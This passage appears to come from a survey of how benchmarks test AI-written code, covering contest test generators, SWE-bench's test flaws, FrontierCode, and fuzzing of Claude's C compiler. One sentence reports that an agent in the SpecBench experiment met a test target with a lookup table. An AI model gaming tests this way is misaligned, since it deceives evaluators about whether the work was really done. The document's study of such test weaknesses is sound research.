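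Zhou and colleagues also removed each type of generated input in turn. False accepts rose from 1.3% to 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs, to 1.6% without the random and extreme inputs, and to 1.4% without the inputs designed to cause timeouts. The last difference is within the margin of error, perhaps because the extreme inputs already exposed most of the slow programs.

### Learning from failed submissions

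SAGA, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, starts from mistakes contestants actually made, instead of guessing at possible ones as AutoCode does. It pairs a contestant's correct solution with the same person's last failed attempt. A language model compares the two and writes a script that produces inputs on which they give different outputs. The model also studies ten correct solutions per problem to find the special cases they handle. For a task about pairs of players numbered 1 to N, these might include the pairs (1, 2) and (N, N − 1). A correct solution supplies the expected outputs for the tests.

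Ma and colleagues compared SAGA with other methods on TCGBench-Lite, a set of 270 problems from contests since June 2024, with an average of 41 wrong submissions per problem. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests for every method in the comparison.

| Method | Wrong programs caught, 20 tests | Wrong programs caught, 50 tests | Problems with every wrong program caught, 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and outputs (TestChain) | 66% | 68% | 12% |
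| EvalPlus-style mutation | 68% | 71% | 15% |
| Random inputs | 78% | 81% | 17% |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 85% | 88% | 26% |
| SAGA, failed attempts only | 84% | 88% | 27% |
| SAGA, both | 86% | 91% | 33% |

Mutation did worse than random inputs, probably because its small changes will not turn a short example into a chain of 100,000 nodes.

At least one wrong program passed even SAGA's tests on two thirds of the problems. This matters most for scores such as pass@100 that allow many attempts.

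SAGA may have an unfair advantage if the failed attempts it uses are also among the submissions it is tested on. That cannot explain most of its lead, since the version given only correct solutions still caught 88% of the wrong submissions. Much of the benefit may come from having a correct solution. When the random-input method was given one, its detection rate rose from 81% to 87%, though it caught every wrong program on only 23% of the problems.

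*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses known solutions to revise its tests. GPT-5 writes a test generator and runs the resulting tests on solutions known to be correct or wrong. It then receives a report of every wrong verdict and edits the generator and its commands, for up to three rounds. The share of correct solutions accepted rose from 86.0% to 89.4%, and the share of wrong ones rejected rose from 89.4% to 90.9%. The gains may be smaller on unseen programs, because the same pool of solutions was used both to revise the tests and to score them.

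### Aiming an input at one program

Codeforces contestants can read a rival's code and then try to "hack" it by choosing an input that makes it fail. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) built TestCase-Eval from 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 wrong submissions to measure how well models do this. Given a problem and one wrong program, the best model, Qwen3-32B, wrote an input that broke the program 43.8% of the time. Two human experts succeeded 93.3% of the time, though they attempted only 20 of the problems.

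Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of the programs that gave a wrong answer but only 21% of those that were too slow. Yet when it wrote 20 inputs per problem without seeing any of the wrong programs, those inputs together caught 95.7% of them, close to the experts' 97.2%. Models were therefore much better at producing a varied set of tests than at working out how a particular program would fail.

*CodeHacker* uses an agent that both reads and runs the target program. For example, the agent can check whether the program mishandles disconnected graphs by running it on a graph with two unconnected points. It can also use Python to calculate how many steps the program would take on its worst input, or whether a number would overflow. Once it has planned an attack, it writes a generator for the full-sized input. The attack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it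 correctly, and the target fails.

CodeHacker has a special attack for programs that compare strings only by hash code. Such programs treat two different strings as equal if their codes match, which is called a collision. With about a billion possible codes, two random strings have about a one-in-a-billion chance of colliding. But 37,000 random strings form nearly 700 million pairs, so the chance that at least one pair collides is about half. CodeHacker therefore generates a large pool of strings and searches it for a collision. For some common hash functions, it can calculate a collision directly. Few programs were vulnerable to this attack, but it worked on all those it targeted.

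The targets came from about 6,000 wrong submissions that the CodeContests+ tests had accepted. CodeHacker broke 65% of its targets with DeepSeek V3.2 (24% with the model's extended reasoning off) and 51% with GPT-5 mini. These rates are not comparable with those on TestCase-Eval, where models had only one try and could not run the program.

Adding CodeHacker's successful attacks to the CodeContests+ tests raised the share of wrong submissions rejected from 85.7% to 96.3% on 1,000 ordinary problems, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on another 1,000 that needed special checkers. The share of correct submissions accepted fell by about 0.2 percentage points in each group. However, the wrong submissions probably include the ones CodeHacker attacked, so the new tests may reject a smaller share of other wrong programs.

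The effect appears smaller for new programs written by language models. With the added tests, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its previously accepted programs failed. Qwen3-32B's score without extended reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, a loss of about 7% of its accepted programs.

Models can also be trained for this kind of attack. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) rewards a model for writing a test that a correct solution passes and a particular wrong program fails. In one example, a model made 32 attempts at a hard AtCoder problem, and three passed all the public tests. A single generated test then rejected two of those three.

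### Expert tests and a perfect score

*AetherCode* combines generated tests with tests that 67 contest experts designed to catch known wrong solutions. Its 456 problems come from olympiads and university contests. The researchers had people check every validator and collected more than 30,000 human solutions. A smaller team of experienced problem setters then reviewed every problem's tests, partly because some problems had few known wrong solutions.

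The finished suites accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every wrong one. The researchers kept adding tests to reach this perfect score, so it doesn't measure how the suites would do on new programs. The evidence on correct programs is also limited for some problems, since each problem is guaranteed only five. A suite that wrongly rejected 10% of correct programs would still have a 59% chance of accepting all five.

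### The same tests, different scores

The table below shows results from three comparisons of contest test collections, all run on human submissions. Each cell gives the share of correct programs accepted, then the share of wrong programs rejected. HARDTESTGEN produced the HardTests collection, while a language model wrote TACO's test inputs directly. The last column covers the 1,000 ordinary problems.

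| Tests | Zhou and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | *CodeHacker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% / 92.3% | 85.2% / 81.5% | 99.0% / 76.3% |
| TACO | 73.1% / 88.5% | – | 96.5% / 83.7% |
| HardTests | 74.2% / 87.9% | 68.1% / 89.2% | 98.3% / 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% / 91.4% | 83.8% / 89.4% | 96.0% / 85.7% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% / 96.3% | – | – |
| CodeContests-O | – | 89.4% / 90.9% | – |
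| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's attacks | – | – | 95.9% / 96.3% |

Results are comparable within a column but not between columns. The CodeContests tests accept 54% of correct programs in one comparison and 99% in another, probably in large part because CodeHacker discarded invalid tests before measuring. Invalid tests reject correct and wrong programs alike, so removing them raises the share of correct programs accepted and lowers the share of wrong ones rejected. The 92.3% of wrong programs rejected in the first column therefore includes many that failed because of invalid tests.

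The results also depend on which programs were tested. Cai and colleagues left out any submission that failed to run on the public tests, and any supposedly correct one that did not pass them. In each column, the researchers' own method best balances the two rates, and no comparison includes all three of the new methods.

### Why unfiltered collections inflate scores

TC-Bench, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, gives much lower scores. The table shows the share of wrong programs that each method's valid tests rejected, for three of the models:

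| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and outputs (CRUX) | 29% | 24% | 17% |
| Outputs by majority vote (PSEUDO) | 27% | 36% | 12% |
| Outputs from a brute-force solution (ALGO) | 24% | 31% | 29% |
| LiveCodeBench-style generators | 58% | 62% | 59% |
| HardTests-style generators | 51% | 63% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 4's 63% is the highest result in the main comparison. The last two methods benefit from taking their outputs from a correct program, because more of their tests are valid and remain in use.

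The score is lower than SAGA's 91% on TCGBench-Lite for two main reasons. Luo and colleagues allow about as many tests as the rank of each problem's failure matrix, usually far fewer than 50. They also keep fewer than 2% of the original wrong submissions, after removing the easiest and most repetitive ones.

This filtering can change a generator's score a lot. Suppose a problem has 100 wrong submissions. Ninety make the same obvious mistake, and the other ten each have a different rare fault. One generator catches only the obvious mistake, while another also catches five of the rare faults. On all 100 submissions, the generators score 90% and 95%. If the collection keeps only one submission with the obvious mistake and all ten with rare faults, they score 9% and 55%.

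Taking a smaller random sample does not solve this, because common mistakes remain common in the sample. On 100 problems, Luo and colleagues found that 20 randomly chosen wrong programs per problem gave scores similar to those from the full collection. Keeping only five hard ones gave lower scores, but five programs are too few to represent all the mistakes on a complex problem, so a future method could get a perfect score by catching just those five.

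A score on a filtered collection better shows which generator finds unusual faults, but it does not estimate how often a suite will accept wrong programs in practice. If a model makes mostly common mistakes, a suite that scores 63% on TC-Bench may catch nearly all of them. The unfiltered rate is more relevant for estimating how often wrong programs will pass, provided the submissions resemble the programs the suite will judge.

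### Coding agents as test writers in 2026

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* tested current coding agents on 106 AtCoder problems. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran in two different agents. Each agent was given only the task description and one correct solution, so it could not tailor its tests to the programs it would be scored on. The researchers then ran up to 50 of each agent's inputs per problem on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected.

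The agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of the wrong submissions, compared with 93.6% for AtCoder's official tests. The same number of random inputs caught about 83%. These figures do not count a timeout as a catch, which is why the official tests miss some submissions that they originally rejected. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the agents' tests catch slow programs, the kind that Qwen3-32B was worst at exposing on TestCase-Eval.

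The AtCoder problems may also have been in the models' training data. To avoid this, the researchers chose 41 Codeforces problems from spring 2026. On these, 50 inputs from one agent caught 95.2% of the wrong programs, better than all five existing methods the researchers reproduced.

The agents also found faults that the official tests had missed. Of 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted, at least 906 (4.4%) failed on a valid input. No single agent found more than 597 of them, so even strong agents missed some that others caught.

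To confirm these failures, the researchers used a separate validator to check each input and eight accepted solutions to establish the expected output. They discarded another 1,094 submissions because every input that had made them fail was invalid. They also withdrew 125 of one agent's findings after running more accepted solutions, most of which agreed with the supposedly faulty program. All but two of those findings came from a single problem on which the original eight solutions had produced the wrong expected output.

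## Repository patches and a compiler

A contest problem suits fuzzing because its description defines the allowed inputs, and a solution reads one input and prints one answer. Most professional programming means changing a large existing program, which is much harder to fuzz. A compiler is easier to fuzz despite its size, because its input is a text file and a published standard defines what the compiler should do with that file.

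### How SWE-bench judges a patch

A patch is a set of edits to a code base. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each built from an issue that the project's developers resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. It does not see the tests, which come in two groups:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own patch is in place.
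- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after that patch, so a failure means that the candidate has broken something else.

The candidate must pass every test in both groups. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, passing the first group "means the edit solves the issue", but that is true only if the tests check everything the issue asks for.

Most of the research uses one of two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and screened out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

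Even a sound test can lead to a wrong verdict, because SWE-bench parses test results from a text log. In one Django task, the log showed a test's name on one line and its result on the next, beside a comment. The parser mistook the comment, "Regression for #9362", for the test's name. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repaired the parser, which changed the recorded tests for more than half of the tasks in both subsets. The repair alone exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that had counted as correct.

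### Why patches are hard to fuzz

Fuzzing a function like the one in problem 58 requires a generator for two lists of numbers. A patch seldom has such a simple input. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue in Django, a web framework, about the code that starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. The patch has to pass the database password to that program through an environment variable. The input is the connection settings plus the existing environment variables, and the result is a running program instead of a returned value. Someone has to write code that sets all this up and records what the program received, and most of that code can't be reused for the next issue.

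The result may also depend on hidden state, such as files, database records or values stored by an earlier call. If the candidate and the reference start from slightly different states, they can disagree even though both are correct. Resetting all state before each run avoids this but makes thousands of runs slow.

The developers' patch is also only one of several valid fixes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, cite a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in their text from the developers' version, and some of the 45 changed a different part of the code. Valid fixes can also behave differently where the issue doesn't specify a detail.

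A disagreement with the reference is therefore weaker evidence of an error than it is for a contest problem. Wu and colleagues report that PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests to look for such disagreements, found them in 260 (29.6%) of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Some later papers count every disagreement as an error. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites 29.6% as the share of patches that were incorrect.

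### Strengthened test suites

Repository patches are difficult to fuzz, so researchers have mostly asked language models to write a few more tests per task, with the developers' patch as the reference.

UTBoost gives GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the code base. The model narrows down where a new test belongs, first to a file, then a function, then a range of lines, and writes the test. If a candidate patch and the reference patch get different results, two of the researchers examine the case by hand.

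One of the gaps they found concerns seaborn, a plotting library. The issue asks for a function that fits a curve to points to cope with missing values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that, in simplified form, begins like this:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()       # drop the missing x values
y = data["y"].dropna()       # drop the missing y values
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("different numbers of values")
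```

The developers' test has missing values in both columns, so the lengths match and the patch passes. UTBoost added a test with a missing value only in x, which makes the patch raise an error. Neither test would expose a worse fault. If x is missing in row 2 and y in row 5, both columns lose one value and the lengths match, but the code pairs the x from row 3 with the y from row 2 and fits a curve to points that are not in the data.

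UTBoost's added tests rejected 170 of 599 accepted patches (28.4%) for 23 tasks in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) for 26 tasks in Verified, but these were only the tasks where the researchers had found a gap in the original tests. The share is far smaller across all accepted patches. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified, the tests rejected 105, or about 1%.

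SWE-ABS, which Boxi Yu also helped to develop, rejected twenty times as many. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and revises any that seem to depend on how the reference patch happens to work. It then adds tests for lines the patch affects that no test has run yet.

In the second stage, GPT-5 writes variants of the reference patch, aiming for subtle mistakes that the original tests miss. These mutants are more realistic than a swapped comparison sign. Models then vote on whether each variant behaves differently from the reference. If a variant they consider wrong passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If a variant they consider equivalent fails a test, that test is too strict, and GPT-5 loosens it.

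The final tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first batch of tests caused most of the drop, lowering the agents' scores by 10.3 percentage points on average. Adding tests for unexecuted lines brought the drop to only 11.3 points, while tests based on the wrong variants brought it to 14.6. As with single functions, executing more code helped less than testing for particular mistakes.

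PROBE, a tool by Li, Xu and colleagues, starts by generating variants of the functions that the reference patch changes, using both fixed rules and a language model. It keeps the variants that pass all the original tests. At least one variant survived on 77% of the tasks in Verified. Some survivors may be equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the correct code, so 77% may overstate the share of tasks with gaps in their tests.

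A model then writes tests aimed at the survivors. PROBE keeps a test only if the reference passes it, at least one survivor fails it, and it gives the same result after rewrites that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. The last condition, together with a language model's review, is meant to remove tests that only one particular implementation can pass.

In another Django issue, such a test caught a fault that the developers' test missed. Fixing the issue meant changing the output format of `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page. A second function, `urlize()`, reads that output when it turns web addresses into links, so the developers updated both. The agent Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the developers' test never calls `urlize()`. PROBE's test runs the two together and checks the finished link. Fuzzing `escape()` alone would have missed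 the fault however many inputs it used, because the fault was in `urlize()`, which Trae's patch had not changed.

| Added tests | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Drop in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 with a newly rejected patch | 0.7 points on average (top 30 agents) |
| SWE-ABS | 251 with a newly rejected patch | 14.6 points on average (top 30 agents) |
| PROBE | 211 with new tests | 4.2% to 9.0% (top 10 agents) |

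The difference between SWE-ABS and PROBE could mean that SWE-ABS finds more faults or that it rejects more valid patches. There is some evidence for the second. The researchers read the added tests for all 500 tasks, found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch, and corrected these before calculating the results above. Yet leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks account for 23% of the rejections even after the corrections. Either those issues are unusually easy to get wrong, or some of the corrected tests are still too strict.

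The password issue shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rejected patch is wrong. The developers' patch converts the password to text before passing it on. Twenty-five accepted patches leave out this step, and SWE-ABS rejects them by testing a password that is not text, such as a whole number. Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords. The 25 patches are wrong if Django's users may set one. Otherwise, the test checks an input that the task does not allow.

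Yu, Cao and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories. No category covered valid patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so this analysis does not show how common those are.

### Correct patches that the tests reject

The original tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject correct patches, and the best evidence for this comes from the company that selected the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

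- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for something the description did not mention.
- The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue asks for diagrams that show the types of a function's parameters. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. A patch that draws correct diagrams but has no function of that name fails before the first test runs.

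The tests for one SymPy task are too wide. The developers fixed three issues with one patch and wrote tests for all three, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, even if the other 362 are flawless. If a correct patch failed on all 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

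Models can exceed such a limit if they have memorised the developers' patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce reference patches or details of task descriptions from memory. Narrow tests therefore favour models that saw the answer in training over models that find their own. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

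Adding tests cannot solve this problem, because a patch still has to pass the original ones. The top agent's score of 62.2% under SWE-ABS therefore leaves out any correct patches that the original tests rejected. In the extreme case, if the agent had written correct patches for all 82 flawed tasks and the tests had rejected every one, its true score would be 78.6%, close to the 78.8% it had before SWE-ABS. The true score is probably lower, but the two errors are large enough that neither reported score is a reliable estimate of how many issues the agent fixed.

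OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its tests also have gaps, so harder tasks do not seem to come with better tests. On 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, SWE-ABS lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points. This overstates the drop for the whole benchmark, because SWE-ABS drew the 150 from tasks that at least one agent had solved.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

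A project's maintainers also care about qualities that no test of behaviour can measure. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Cognition that measures whether a maintainer would merge a patch into the project. Maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

Tests are only part of the grading. Other checks limit which files a patch may change, or have a language model review the code's style. Any tests the model writes must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

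Task writers look for both kinds of error. They write a lazy or deliberately wrong solution and try to get it accepted, then write a valid solution unlike the reference and see if the grading rejects it. For tasks with many possible designs, a language model can adjust the tests to fit the names the candidate solution uses, which would solve the `get_annotation` problem. But the model might also change the tests so that they miss a real fault.

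One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream. A fuzzer could never distinguish this patch from one that uses the function for every line, because the output is the same today. But if someone later sends warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scored zero.

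Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some criteria require a model to fix every instance of a bug when the description mentions only one, much as the Django developers had to update both `escape()` and `urlize()`. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts met every blocking criterion. The other attempts did not necessarily contain wrong code.

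The benchmark also provides evidence that a patch can be a poor oracle even after developers have reviewed and accepted it. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the merged version. One merged change had a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

Outsiders cannot easily check FrontierCode because its tasks are private to keep them out of training data. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as accepting fewer wrong solutions and in another as both accepting fewer wrong solutions and rejecting fewer correct ones.

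### Claude's C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust, and the copies had no internet access while they wrote it.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including the "torture" tests of GCC, an open-source compiler. It also compiled large programs such as the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors.

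Carlini also used GCC as an oracle during development. When a kernel fails to start, it is hard to tell which of its thousands of files the new compiler got wrong. His test program therefore compiled a random selection of the files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC, repeating this until it had narrowed down the cause. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs.

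The agents worked on failing tests until they passed, so the 99% was a target as well as a measurement. An agent in the SpecBench experiment had met a similar target with a lookup table. Claude's compiler could build Linux, so it was clearly genuine, but it might still have worked much better on the code used to develop it than on other programs.

Fuzzing supported that suspicion. Regehr (2026), whose group at the University of Utah developed the program generators Csmith and YARPGen, cites results that someone posted on the compiler's GitHub page. Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, producing incorrect instructions without reporting an error. With so few programs, the true rates could be from about 8% to 22% for Csmith and 2% to 11% for YARPGen.

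A compiler can fail at such rates and still pass 99% of a test suite, because a test written by a person usually checks one feature, while a generated program can combine hundreds of operations. If a program has 1,000 operations and the compiler gets one in 6,700 wrong, it will miscompile 14% of such programs. RISE, an industry project that runs both generators on GCC continuously, finds bugs that even GCC's own test suite misses.

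### How each generator gets the expected output

Csmith generates programs without their expected output, so it needs differential testing. The tester compiles each program with two compilers, or with one compiler both with and without optimisation, and compares what the resulting executables print.

YARPGen in effect contains an interpreter that tracks the variables' values as it writes a program, so it can predict the number the finished program should print. The tester needs no second compiler, but a mistake in YARPGen's own arithmetic would look like a compiler bug.

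Both methods require programs with only one correct result. The C standard leaves many situations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest value that a signed integer can hold, and a compiler may then do anything. The 1999 version of the standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and 52 more situations in which a compiler may choose between several results. Csmith guards risky operations with checks that run inside the generated program. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes how YARPGen avoids undefined behaviour without such checks. YARPGen has found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler.

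### Eleven fixes and two clean nights

Regehr ran YARPGen on Claude's compiler in a loop. Whenever it found a miscompiled program, he used a tool called C-Vise to cut the program down to a few lines that still triggered the fault. He gave the short version to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and asked it to fix the compiler and add a regression test.

One of the shortened programs stores 3,357,492,005 in an unsigned 32-bit variable, divides it by 3 as a 64-bit number and prints the result, which should be 1,119,164,001. The error probably came from a shortcut for division that is valid only for numbers in the signed 32-bit range, which ends at 2,147,483,647. The compiler had wrongly assumed that every unsigned 32-bit number falls within that range.

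Ten of the eleven bugs that Codex fixed also involved the size or sign of integers. Regehr describes most of them as mistakes a programmer would make without reading the C standard carefully, and says serious compilers would not have them. In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds faults in the optimiser, but Claude's compiler does very little optimisation.

Codex went badly wrong once, when C-Vise had reduced a program until it contained undefined behaviour. There was nothing in the compiler to fix, and Regehr discarded the attempt. An invalid test input can do more damage in a repair loop than a false reject does in a benchmark, because the agent may change correct code to make the test pass.

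After the eleventh fix, about 200,000 YARPGen programs ran overnight without a miscompile. Regehr then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs and found no miscompiles there either. He had not used Csmith to find any of the eleven bugs, yet the failure rate on its programs had fallen from about 14% to almost nothing, so the fixes were not merely special cases for YARPGen's programs.

By the 3/n rule, 200,000 independently generated programs without a miscompile put the failure probability below about 0.000015 per program, with 95% confidence.

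YARPGen's limit should be a little higher, because Regehr kept fixing the compiler until a run came out clean. He tested about 12 versions, counting the original, and each had a small chance of passing by luck. Allowing for all 12 gives a limit of ln(12/0.05)/200,000, or about 0.000027. Csmith's overnight run tested only the final version, so its limit stays at 0.000015.

Even that risk adds up over a large project. If a project had 10,000 files that resembled Csmith's programs, and the failure probability were at the limit, the compiler would have a 14% chance of getting at least one wrong.

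### Faults outside the bound

However, the limit applies only to programs that the two tools generate, and real files do not resemble Csmith's programs. The generated programs use only part of the C language, and Regehr has no doubt that the compiler has more bugs in how it handles the rest.

A clean fuzzing run can leave many bugs undiscovered. In 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith programs on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a miscompile, which by the same rule puts the failure probability below 0.000003. YARPGen, which generates different kinds of programs, still found many bugs in mainstream compilers that Csmith could not find.

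Comparing outputs also does not measure speed. A fuzzer cannot detect a missing optimisation, because the output is correct without it. According to Carlini, programs from Claude's compiler run less efficiently with all its optimisations on than programs from GCC with all of them off. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a review by an experienced compiler writer, found code for avoiding repeated calculations that appeared to have no effect on the result.

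The clearest gap involves programs that a compiler should refuse to translate. The C standard requires an error message for certain mistakes, such as trying to add two structures:

```c
struct point { int x, y; } p, q;

int main(void) {
    return p + q;      /* not allowed: "+" needs numbers or pointers */
}
```

The reviewer at Shape of Code found that Claude's compiler misses many such mistakes, including arithmetic on structures and repeated declarations of the same name, because it hardly checks types. Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so they cannot expose this kind of fault, and none of Regehr's eleven fixes concerned it. Building Linux would not expose it either, since the kernel's source is already free of these mistakes.

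Finding these faults requires test programs that each break a known rule and should produce an error message. Shape of Code points to a free collection of such tests, which covers 80 sections of the C standard that state what a program must not do.
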